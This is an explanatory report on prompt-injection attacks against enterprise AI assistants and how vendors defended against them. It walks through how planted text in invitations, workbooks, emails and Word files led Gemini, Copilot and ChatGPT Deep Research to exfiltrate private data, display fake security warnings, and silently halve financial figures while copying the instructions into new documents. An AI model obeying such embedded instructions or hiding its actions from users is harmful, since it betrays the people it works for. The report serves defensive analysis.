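The stolen data never left Google Calendar, so the theft involved no image, link or outside server. Blocking images would not have stopped it, and neither would Google's improved checks on web addresses. Calendar entries written by one person can be read by others, so an assistant that can write entries can pass on information without contacting any outside server.

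Google had reason to expect this. In tests by Shi and colleagues, planted text had often made Gemini write private data into a calendar event. Those tests covered only the model, and Miggo showed that the method also worked on the finished product. Nassi and colleagues had already made Gemini add events to a victim's calendar, but not as a way to send out stolen data.

Google ran a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but Çıtak reports that it missed this one. The model probably missed it because the request looked ordinary. A manager might well ask Gemini to summarise Tuesday's meetings and put the summary in her calendar.

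SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says that the attack created the events without user interaction. The victim did have to ask about her schedule, but Gemini evidently didn't ask her to approve the new event. The year before, Google had promised confirmations for risky operations on Workspace data, but it may not have regarded adding an event as one. Nassi and colleagues had suggested that the assistant should ask the user before an agent uses a second tool while answering a single request. That rule would have covered this case, because Gemini used one tool to read the calendar and another to create the event.

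Even then, the confirmation would have helped only if it showed her the description and who could read it. A rule limiting who can read the summary, like those in FIDES, would be safer because the software could refuse to write the summary into an event that outsiders can see.

Google had dealt with the flaw by the time Miggo's report came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) also says Google added protections.

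### A spreadsheet with a false login button

Security researcher Adam Logue found another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could draw diagrams in Mermaid, a notation for describing boxes and arrows in a few lines of text, which a program turns into a picture. A writer can also set the boxes' colours and shapes and attach links to them, so a box with the right colours and a short label can look like a button.

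Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes an attack that starts with an Excel workbook. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, instructions in white text across several sheets changed its task in stages. Copilot searched the user's recent company email instead of summarising the workbook. It converted what it found into hexadecimal, a code that writes each character as a pair of digits or letters, and put the result into a web address. It then drew a diagram that looked like a login button and linked to that address. When the user clicked the button, her browser sent the encoded emails to the attacker's server.

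This is close to the chain Rehberger reported in early 2024, except that he hid the data in invisible characters, while Logue's button hid the whole address. Microsoft had since restricted the links in Copilot's answers, but the restrictions evidently didn't apply to a link inside a diagram, because different software displayed it.

Searching the mailbox made Logue's attack more dangerous, because it reached email that had nothing to do with the workbook. EchoLeak took only what was already in the context, although it needed no click. Logue's attack did need one, but the false login button gave the user a plausible reason to click, since people who work with company documents often have to sign in again before they can see one.

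Logue reported the flaw on 15 August 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025), and Microsoft had fixed it by September. The fix removed live links from the diagrams, so users could still see the diagrams but no longer click on them. This defence is deterministic, but it leaves the earlier steps of the attack unchanged. The published accounts describe no change by Microsoft that would stop a workbook from starting a search of the user's email.

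Microsoft paid Logue nothing because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of its bounty programme at the time, according to a digest of his post on daily.dev. The decision did not reflect how serious the flaw was, and Microsoft did repair it. But researchers who hope to be paid will look first at products that are in scope, even though Copilot can read much of what a company writes down.

### A shared document in a company-wide search

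GeminiJack, an attack that the security company Noma published in December 2025, could affect anyone in a targeted company who ran a search, whereas an attack sent to one person by email or invitation depends on what that person asks. It worked on Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for companies, and on Vertex AI Search, a service for building search systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day.

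The attacker puts instructions in a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email. When any employee later runs a standard search, the system may retrieve the planted item along with genuine ones, according to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025). Gemini then follows the instructions and looks for sensitive material in the sources it can search. In Noma's demonstration, the results were placed in the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent them out when it tried to load the image. Rehberger had used the same method against Bard two years earlier.

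The attacker has far more chances when many people are searching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one search in a thousand retrieves the planted document. An employee who makes five searches a day then has about a 0.5% chance of retrieving it that day. If 500 employees do the same, the chance that at least one of them retrieves it is about 92%. The attacker doesn't need to know which employee it will be, but can get only what that employee's search can reach.

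SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma calling GeminiJack "an architectural weakness". Noma sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that description, but the description is fair because a company-wide search inevitably mixes documents by many authors.

*GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reports, from Noma's account, that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with retrieved material and separated the two products. The separation limits how far one planted document can spread. But employees who use Gemini Enterprise still need to search documents that other people wrote, and those documents can still contain hidden instructions.

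### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

In all the earlier thefts that used an image or a link, the victim's browser made the first request. Even in EchoLeak, where a Microsoft server contacted the attacker, the browser first had to contact Microsoft. A company could in principle notice the browser's request on its network or block the address.

ShadowLeak worked without the user's browser. It used Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025 to carry out long research tasks on its own. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, where it can open web pages, and a user can connect it to her Gmail account. In *ShadowLeak*, Radware, the security company that found the flaw, describes an email with instructions hidden in its HTML by tiny letters, white text or layout tricks. The user doesn't have to open the email, because Deep Research reads the attacker's email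 along with the others when she asks for a report that draws on her inbox and the web.

The instructions tell Deep Research to collect private details from her messages and open a web address that includes them. OpenAI's server makes the request, so the attacker's log records a visit from OpenAI rather than from the victim's company. Because the request doesn't go through her browser, a content security policy can't block it, and she sees no broken image or strange link. Only ordinary traffic between her and ChatGPT passes through the company's firewall.

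A company in this position can disconnect the mailbox or turn off browsing. Otherwise it must rely on OpenAI, which runs the server and can restrict the addresses its agent opens. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware published its findings on 18 September and says OpenAI confirmed and fixed the vulnerability.

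The attack required the user to connect Gmail and give Deep Research a task that involved the web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. But OpenAI offered the product for this kind of use. Deep Research with a mailbox and a browser has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta as soon as the user switches it on, and it may read many emails and web pages before anyone looks at its work.

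In August 2025, Zenity presented AgentFlayer, an attack in which hidden text in a document made ChatGPT search the victim's connected Google Drive for secret keys and leak them through an image address. ChatGPT was later barred from adding data to web addresses. In January 2026, Radware published ZombieAgent, a related attack that got around this ban by giving ChatGPT a ready-made address for each character. The order in which ChatGPT opened the addresses spelled out the stolen text.

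### Where a restriction would have helped

The five main cases differ most in what the assistant could reach and how the data left.

| Case | Who could plant the text | Request that loaded it | Data in reach | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini invitation study | Anyone whose invitation, email or shared document reached the user | A question about events or email | Event titles and email subjects, in the tests | A web page that Gemini opened on the phone |
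| Miggo's calendar attack | Anyone who could invite the user | A question about her schedule | Private meetings | A new calendar event |
| Logue's Copilot attack | Anyone who could get a workbook to the user | A summary of that workbook | Recent company email | A link in a diagram, after a click |
| GeminiJack | Anyone who could send or share an item that the search covered | A routine company search | Email, calendars and documents | An image address |
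| ShadowLeak | Anyone who could email the user | A research task that used her inbox | Connected Gmail account | A request from OpenAI's servers |

Keeping strangers' text out would have prevented most of these attacks but made the assistants much less useful. Nassi and colleagues expect that more people will become able to get text to the assistants. They warn that an attacker could put instructions in the name of a restaurant on Google Maps, which could reach any user who asked Gemini for somewhere to eat. They also point out that some phones summarise notifications automatically, so an attack could work without the user asking anything. They did not test either idea.

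Users cannot protect themselves by asking more carefully, because these requests, to check a schedule and to summarise a workbook, were ordinary and sensible uses of an assistant.

Blocking the route each published attack used to send data out stopped that attack, but researchers kept finding new routes. Microsoft had dealt with links in Copilot's text before Logue found them in its diagrams. Miggo's attack suggests that new routes will keep appearing, because almost any function that lets people share work can also carry stolen data.

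In three of the cases, the assistant took an action that the user's request could not have required. It created an event when asked about a schedule, searched the mailbox when asked to summarize one workbook, and used a tool in response to "thanks". If the software had decided which tools each request needed before the model read any outside text, as CaMeL does with its plan, the assistant would have had no tool for carrying out the planted instructions. This limit would sometimes block actions the user wanted, for example when a user asks for "whatever follow-up is needed", but it would not depend on detecting the attacker's words.

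It would have done less against GeminiJack and ShadowLeak, because the users' requests were so broad. An employee who searches the whole company's files wants the assistant to look everywhere, and someone who asks for research across her inbox and the web has asked for both private data and outside pages. In these cases, the restriction has to limit where private data may go. For ShadowLeak, that means a rule on OpenAI's servers that stops the agent from opening any address it built from, or chose because of, the contents of the user's email.

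## Early 2026: permissions and confidentiality labels

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised confidential emails that companies had configured it to exclude. The cause was a mistake in Microsoft's code, not an attack, so the incident is a fair test of how well a confidentiality label keeps material from an assistant in ordinary use.

### Labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts

An administrator can keep Copilot away from items labelled "Confidential" by adding a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which restricts what software may do with them. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a post on the Microsoft 365 for IT Pros blog for administrators, describes a rule that covers every email, Office file and PDF with that label. It also reports a test of the rule with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project,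 Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

He ran this test after Microsoft had repaired the fault. Before the repair, the rule had failed in Sent Items and Drafts, two folders that every mailbox has. In a service advisory issued on 3 February 2026 (CW1226324), Microsoft said a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled messages in those folders. Other folders don't seem to have had the problem. Microsoft later specified that the fault affected emails the user had written, in the desktop version of Outlook.

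According to a log of Microsoft's alerts from that day, seen by the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft found the cause and started deploying a patch within three hours of recording the fault. Microsoft later dated the fault to 21 January, so it was already at least thirteen days old. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros takes this to be the day customers first reported it, in which case Copilot may have been ignoring the rule for much longer. The Stack found it unclear whether the date referred to those reports or to an update that broke the rule. On 19 February Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach the last affected customers.

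TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) notes that customers had set up their labels and rules correctly, that Britain's National Health Service had flagged the problem internally, and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations it affected.

Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since people may read their own sent mail, but it doesn't address the failure of the label rule. Delegated permissions already stop Copilot from showing an employee what she can't open. A company adds a label rule to stop the assistant from processing material that she may read, perhaps because of a contract with a client, and the fault let Copilot process such material anyway.

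The rule also limits what an attack like EchoLeak could take, because it keeps labelled passages out of the context. While the fault lasted, labelled mail in those two folders lacked this protection. There is no report of anyone exploiting the fault, though Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether data had left any organisation.

A DLP rule is deterministic, but the label is only a tag on the message, so the rule works only if the code that checks the tag runs on every path by which Copilot can reach the message. If the check doesn't run, Copilot gives a fuller answer without showing an error. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder should have been easy. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, told The Stack that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code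 push". The same is true of the permission checks in any cloud service, so it's a reason to test labels rather than to stop using them.

### Oversharing, a broken rule and an injection

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comic sketch posted on 1 December 2026 by Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm. In the sketch, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

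Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury told John, without giving figures, that his company Zenity had seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury demonstrated attacks on Copilot at Black Hat in 2024.

Copilot breaks no rule in the sketch, because Brenda has permission to open the file. This is oversharing, which Microsoft calls one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. John lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has checked in years. Such files used to be fairly safe because finding them took so long. Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Brenda isn't looking for the plan, but the search finds it when she asks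 about her goals.

Oversharing, the label fault and indirect prompt injection can all cause Copilot to use a file it shouldn't, but they need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oversharing | The user can open too much | Correct the permissions, or keep the site out of Copilot's searches |
| Label fault | Copilot ignores a rule that forbids it to use an item | The vendor repairs the code, and customers test the rule |
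| Injection | An outsider's text steers access that is otherwise correct | Limit outside text, exit channels and actions |

Correcting permissions would not have prevented the label fault, since the users had written the emails themselves. A working label rule would have hidden the restructuring plan only if someone had labelled it. Both remedies can limit the damage from an injection like EchoLeak by leaving less for the attacker to steal, but neither stops the injection.

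### What an administrator can set

The slowest remedy is an access review, in which the people responsible for files check who can open them. ITWeb's *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* summarises Microsoft's advice to look for overshared content and for sites that are inactive or have no clear owner. It also warns that removing permissions without knowing why someone granted them can interrupt legitimate work. It cites a Syskit survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers, in which 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% said theirs had completed a thorough review first.

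To act faster on a site known to be sensitive, an administrator can use Restricted Content Discovery, which hides the whole site from Copilot. This SharePoint setting comes with Copilot licences, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends it together with the label rule. However, employees who work with that site every day also lose Copilot's help with it.

Label rules have had several gaps that Microsoft acknowledged:

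- **Older mail.** When Microsoft announced the rule for labelled email in 2025, it covered only messages sent on or after 1 January of that year. Microsoft (2025) still gave this limit in its roadmap that September, after the launch.
- **References.** According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, Copilot would not use a blocked item's content but could still list the item among its sources. A title like "Restructuring Final V3" gives away a good deal by itself.
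- **Files stored elsewhere.** The rule at first covered only Office files kept inside Microsoft 365. In February 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026), Microsoft announced that it would cover local files and other cloud services by late April. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that Office now passes the label directly to the service that processes the file.
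- **Files without a label.** Microsoft plans a control for sensitive files and emails that nobody has labelled, according to WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). It would apply to answers from Cowork, a Copilot feature for longer tasks, and Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. It will depend on other software having already classified the item as sensitive.

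According to WindowsForum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026), by October 2026 a separate label setting blocked all features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that analyse the content of files with the chosen label, but only in supported versions.

Labels can also carry over into new documents. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have taken the highest label found in the data it used. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) had Copilot turn a conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report was marked "Highly Confidential" without his choosing a label. FIDES similarly carries restrictions from its sources into a summary. But Kusenberg explains that the inherited label marks what Copilot produces, and a company still needs a DLP rule to stop Copilot from reading the sources.

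The control aimed most directly at injection excludes outside mail. In April 2025 Microsoft announced in its roadmap that administrators would be able to choose which emails Copilot could summarise, as "deterministic protection" against injection from unfamiliar domains. *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (Ferreira, 2025) reproduces the entry, which gave a planned release date of June 2025, the month Aim published EchoLeak. More than a year later a control of this kind was still in preview and off by default, with general release scheduled for February 2027, according to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*.

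The software compares the sender's domain with a list of the organisation's own domains (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, 2026). If the domain isn't on the list, Copilot can't summarise the message, refer to it or use it in an answer. The rule also applies to mail that arrived before the administrator switched it on, so Copilot can answer the same question differently afterwards. Employees can still read the messages in Outlook.

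Collab365's *Purview keeps external email out of Copilot answers* notes that the control does not inspect the body of the email. This is mostly a strength, because an attacker can't get past it by rewording the instructions. But if a colleague forwards the supplier's email, the sender's domain is the company's own, so the supplier's text would presumably pass. The control also doesn't cover shared documents or uploaded workbooks. Google's Calendar setting that admits invitations only from known senders has similar limits.

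Under another rule, according to Microsoft, Copilot answers from internal data and does not search the web if a prompt contains something like a passport or credit card number. This prevents an obvious leak through web search, but it probably would not have stopped Bargury's 2024 demonstration with the earnings figure, because the user's prompt only asked for a summary of her email.

Audit logs, which record who did what and when, help only after the event. The 2025 preview of the rule for labelled email had no audit records, no alerts and no way to simulate a policy. By 2026, Microsoft was adding Copilot events to its DLP alerts and to Activity Explorer, its tool for reviewing audit records, at least for the web search rule (Microsoft, 2026).

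To find the label fault, an administrator would have needed a record of everything Copilot retrieved, with the label and sender of each item, and would have had to check it for items that should not be there. A log of blocked items would not have revealed the fault, because a rule that doesn't run blocks nothing and adds no entries. The retrieval software should write the record of retrieved items. The sources listed in an answer are a poor substitute, because in EchoLeak and in one of the Slack AI demonstrations the attacker's message was missing from them.

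### Eight passages and four rules

The following example is invented. A finance manager asks her assistant what the office refurbishment will cost and whether anything is still unsettled. The search returns eight passages:

- two from colleagues' emails;
- two from the budget spreadsheet;
- one from a chat;
- one from her own draft email, which she has labelled "Confidential";
- one from a plan for job cuts that someone shared with the whole company by mistake;
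- one from the contractor's latest email.

The contractor's email gives a new, higher price for the flooring. An attacker has broken into the contractor's account and added a hidden instruction to the email. An assistant that followed the instruction would put the budget total into an image address, which would send the total to the attacker, and would report the new price as already approved.

The company could apply any of four rules to this email.

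| Rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Useful work it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Nothing | Theft of the total, a false approval, unwanted actions | None |
| Drop the outside passage | The theft and the false approval | The same text arrives in a colleague's forwarded copy | The new price, and help with all other outside mail |
| Keep it, but forbid links, images and actions | The theft and any unwanted action | The false approval | Clickable links, and follow-up tasks such as sending a reply |
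| Ask the manager first | Whatever she refuses | Everything, if she agrees | Her time and attention |

With no limit, the result depends on whether the model obeys the instruction and whether the vendor has closed the channel used to send the data out. EchoLeak and GeminiJack both worked because the vendors had not yet closed the channels those attacks used.

Microsoft's outside-mail control drops the passage. This stops the attack completely, but the manager now gets the old flooring price, which is wrong, and she would get it even if there were no attack. She might notice the error if a message showed that something had been left out. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a standard message informing users that an organisational policy has restricted some content. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros considers the block effective against injections sent by email, but expects that some people won't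 like losing all their outside mail.

If the software keeps the passage but forbids links, images and actions, the manager gets the new price. The model may still write the image address, but the software displays only plain text and runs no tools. The ban has to last as long as the contractor's text stays in the conversation, because hidden instructions can take effect later, as they did in attacks on Gemini. The false approval could still mislead the manager. The software could reduce this risk by showing which sentences came from an outside sender, but she might believe them anyway.

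Asking her first achieves little here, because she knows the contractor, wants the price and can't see the hidden instruction, so she will say yes. If she makes 20 requests a day and half retrieve outside mail, she will also face ten such questions a day, or about 2,200 in a 220-day working year. Asking just before the assistant sends or changes something would be much more useful, because by then she can see the text and the recipient.

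For someone in her job, the best default seems to be to keep outside email but forbid links, images and actions, with a separate confirmation for each action she does want. Excluding outside email makes more sense for questions that outsiders can do little to answer, such as those about parental leave and company policy that EchoLeak was written to match.

None of the four rules deals with the draft email or the job-cuts plan. A DLP rule should exclude the draft, and someone has to find the plan and correct its permissions. If the company does both and also excludes outside mail, the assistant answers from five passages. If the label fault came back, the assistant would answer from six passages, and the manager would not be able to tell.

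### Restrict first, or watch?

Many companies have decided to put their files in order before they let Copilot search them. Two-thirds of organisations surveyed by CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (July 2026). CoreView's chief executive, Simon Azzopardi, attributes the risk to "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up". Tony Redmond, who runs Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (2026).

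The best argument for restricting an assistant's access is that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the assistant can't open a file, neither Brenda's innocent question nor a stranger's hidden instruction can make it reveal the contents.

Bargury thinks this approach can't keep up. He told Fortune, in remarks quoted by People Matters, that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is like "a game of Whac-a-Mole". Agents work for users, on users' computers, he said, and find data that nobody explicitly gave them access to. He would assume that agents will find sensitive data or misread what a user wants, and "focus on detecting those activities and reacting fast".

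CoreView's own figures give him some support. In its *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot*, 63% of organisations say they defer or limit access reviews because these take too long, and 46% struggle to get employees to complete them. The label fault also supports him if customers did discover it by noticing answers that Copilot should not have given, because a company that had set its restrictions and stopped checking would have missed it.

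But an alert can come too late. In EchoLeak, the data left as soon as the browser displayed the answer, and once Brenda has read something, responding to an alert can't undo that. Monitoring can prevent a leak only if it stops the assistant before the answer appears or the action runs, which makes it another restriction. It also has to pick out bad requests from a great many others, even when they are as ordinary as Brenda's.

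Both sides have a commercial interest. Zenity sells software that monitors AI agents, for which it raised $125 million in August 2026, and CoreView sells a tool for cleaning up SharePoint permissions.

They are also closer than the "Whac-a-Mole" remark suggests, since Bargury recommends several layers of defence. His objection applies most to work done file by file, where new files appear faster than anyone can check them. It applies less to a setting that covers a whole class of content, such as every message from outside the company or everything on the legal department's site. An organisation could apply those settings first, review individual permissions where a leak would do the most harm, and monitor for anything it missed, including failures of the settings themselves.

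Microsoft is building both kinds of control into its products for managing AI agents. In October 2026 it announced Dynamic Permissions and Guardian Agents. Dynamic Permissions would give an agent only the authority an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it, and could require a person to approve actions with serious consequences. Guardian Agents would watch other agents and help contain them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) cautions that an agent with exactly the right access could still come across a malicious instruction in an outside document.

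## March to August 2026: assistants that write documents, send messages and run code

Permissions and labels limit what an assistant can read. By 2026 Copilot could also edit Word documents, remember facts about the user, send messages and run code. Between March and August, researchers published demonstration attacks that misused each of these functions.

### False warnings in email summaries

The security company Permiso put instructions at the end of emails and tested three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarise them: a button above the message in Outlook, a chat pane beside it, and Teams. According to Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, Outlook's button detected a blunt instruction in a short email and refused to summarise it. With a longer, more businesslike email, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane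 was usually more cautious, although in some email programs it followed the instructions. Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

In Permiso's demonstration, that text was a security alert about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link for securing the account. An attacker could hide the instructions with HTML formatting, so the user would see an ordinary email and then a warning that seemed to come from Microsoft. Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, said that people's distrust of suspicious emails "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries" (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). This is plausible, but Permiso did not test it on users.

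Martin and Yeung had shown much the same with Gemini in 2024, and Google had declined to fix it. Permiso went further in one test, where the email made Copilot look up recent Teams messages with a colleague and put them into the attacker's link, so a click could have sent them to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of the report on 23 January, finished its fix on 11 March and published the vulnerability as CVE-2026-26133. It had traced part of the problem to how some programs displayed content and handled links, so the fix may have addressed the link more than the false warning.

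The differences between Outlook and Teams matter to anyone who tests Copilot before introducing it. A company that tried the attack only with Outlook's button might have concluded that Copilot was safe, even though its employees would get their summaries in Teams.

### A report that passes the attack on

A summary usually lasts only as long as the user needs it, but colleagues keep documents and build on them. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, exploited this reuse to make an injection copy itself from one Word document to the next. He published the attack on 28 July 2026 in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, on his blog, En Klype Salt.

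Microsoft says Copilot in Word can draft a document from up to 20 of the user's existing files, emails or meetings. Måløy's malicious file was a market analysis with instructions in white, eight-point text. According to The Hacker News, Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so Copilot received the instructions as ordinary sentences.

The first part of the instructions told Copilot to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting. The second part told it to copy the whole set of instructions into the finished report, again in small white text, and described this as a requirement for tracking sources and keeping the report readable. Copilot did both without telling the user.

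Måløy then removed the original file and attached only the first-quarter report, which Copilot had written. He asked Copilot to draft a report for the second quarter. Copilot again halved the figures and added the instructions to the new file.

Halving every amount is a clever choice for a first report because the columns still add up and the profit margins stay the same. Checking the arithmetic would reveal nothing wrong, so a reviewer would have to compare the figures with the company's accounts to notice the change.

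The errors in the second report would be easier to notice. Suppose a company's revenue was 8.0 million in the first quarter and 8.4 million in the second, a rise of 5%. The first report gives 4.0 million. If the second report compares the two quarters and Copilot halves every figure in it, the first quarter's revenue is halved again to 2.0 million and the second quarter's becomes 4.2 million, a rise of 110%. Someone would probably question that. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed could change only one debt or bank account number.

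A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and Måløy calls his attack an AI worm. In 2024, researchers built an earlier one, Morris II, that targeted email assistants. The abstract of their paper, which Schneier reproduces in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, describes instructions written to make a model repeat them. Nassi and colleagues also listed a worm among their Gemini scenarios but didn't build one. Måløy therefore claims only that his is among the first public demonstrations of a worm spreading through documents in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026) wrote that he had seen plenty of hidden white text before, but none that copied itself.

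### How the file got into the draft

In Måløy's example of how this might happen, an attacker breaks into a website that an employee trusts. She downloads a market analysis from the site and attaches the file to her draft. But in one of his tests, nobody attached the malicious file.

Copilot's drafting feature can use Work IQ, the Microsoft software that selects relevant material from a user's work data. When Måløy asked for a quarterly report, Copilot searched OneDrive, found the market analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and included it. The attacker still had to write a file that Work IQ would select, much as the EchoLeak email had to match the employee's question. But an attacker can easily guess that a quarterly report will draw on an analysis of the company's market.

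Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, to review attached documents before starting a draft, and to check what Copilot produces before sharing it. Reviewing attachments can't protect an employee from a file that Copilot adds by itself. To find hidden instructions in such a file, she would have to see the list of sources before Copilot starts writing and look for white text in each one.

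The attack spreads only when someone starts a new draft or edits with Copilot and an infected document is among the sources, so The Hacker News doesn't count it as zero-click. Its speed depends on how often a company's staff write documents this way, which makes it slower than an ordinary computer worm that can cross a network in minutes.

The attack's spread depends on how often people reuse each document and how often the instructions work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each infected document becomes a source for three later Copilot drafts and that Copilot copies the instructions into half of them. Each document then infects 1.5 others on average, and the fifth round produces about eight new ones. If each document becomes a source for only one later draft, the average falls to 0.5 and the attack soon dies out. Most office documents probably belong in the second group, but templates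 and standing quarterly reports belong in the first because people reuse them repeatedly.

TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* points out that the attack needs no macros (small programs inside a document) and no malware. The infected report contains only text, so a virus scanner that looks for malicious code would find none.

### What the second document no longer shows

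The market analysis clearly came from outside the company. But an employee created the first-quarter report with the company's own software, and it has her name on it. When a colleague uses the report three months later, nothing connects it with the website where the attack began.

Most advice about outside content stops working at this point. A rule that keeps outside documents away from Copilot would have blocked the market analysis but not the infected report. An employee who followed Måløy's advice to distrust outside documents would have no reason to distrust the report either. Microsoft's control on outside email has a similar gap with forwarded messages.

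The damage also becomes harder to investigate, because the original file may be gone by the time someone notices that the second-quarter figures are wrong and traces them to the first-quarter report. The copied instructions are then the best remaining evidence, since an investigator who finds them in one file could search the company's other files for the same text. That works only if Copilot copied them word for word, as it did in Måløy's test.

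Måløy proposes that files written by Copilot should contain a record of their sources and of the changes the model made, according to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*. The record would help people trace an infection afterwards but wouldn't prevent it.

Software could also use such a record for prevention. Files that Copilot generates already inherit their sources' highest sensitivity label, and Microsoft could make them inherit a mark for outside text too. The first-quarter report and every report based on it would then carry the mark, and Copilot could apply stricter rules whenever it used one of them as a source. FIDES already does this with data inside a single task.

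Such a mark would spread to too many documents. Nearly every business report draws on something from outside, such as a supplier's price or a customer's letter. After a year of reuse, most of a company's documents might carry the mark, and rules that applied to all of them would be too burdensome. Someone would need a way to clear a document after checking it, or the software would have to mark single passages instead of whole files.

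### 144 days and two fixes

Måløy first gave Microsoft 90 days to deal with the problem and then extended the period twice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack, with videos and the exact text he had used |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and began work on it |
| 3 April | Microsoft introduced its first fix, a new editing feature called Edit with Copilot |
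| 9 April | Måløy found that his original text no longer worked, but a new version that altered financial figures did |
| 10 April | Microsoft opened a second case |
| 8 June | Måløy moved publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft introduced its second fix, an upgrade of the model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy repeated the whole attack on GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published, with the attack still working |

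The first fix blocked only one text, and Måløy had a replacement the day he tested the fix. The second fix relied on a better model, but Måløy's modified instructions worked on an even newer one, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 had resisted a fixed set of 949 attacks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Måløy's success doesn't directly contradict that result, because the model was different, but it fits what adaptive tests have found since 2025.

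Microsoft told the press that it uses several layers of defence to block malicious instructions "at multiple points", and advised customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot writes, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. CyberInsider (2026) notes that the changes Microsoft made after Måløy's reports blocked his original text and resolved two earlier problems he had found in Copilot. Måløy doesn't dispute this, and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes him as complimentary about Microsoft's cooperation, but he says the class of attack remained open. That matters more to customers than whether the original text is blocked, since attackers can write their own.

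The Hacker News searched the public registers and found no CVE for the Word attack and no separate advisory from Microsoft. A company that relies on such notices to decide what to fix might never have heard of it. Måløy said he published before a fix existed because people can't reduce a risk they don't know about. Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by then. He withheld the text of the instructions, but that probably delays only less skilled attackers, given how quickly he rewrote it himself. Keeping the attack secret would not have delayed skilled attackers either.

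Måløy expects further patches of this kind to fail because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the text may already be influencing the judgement. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness.

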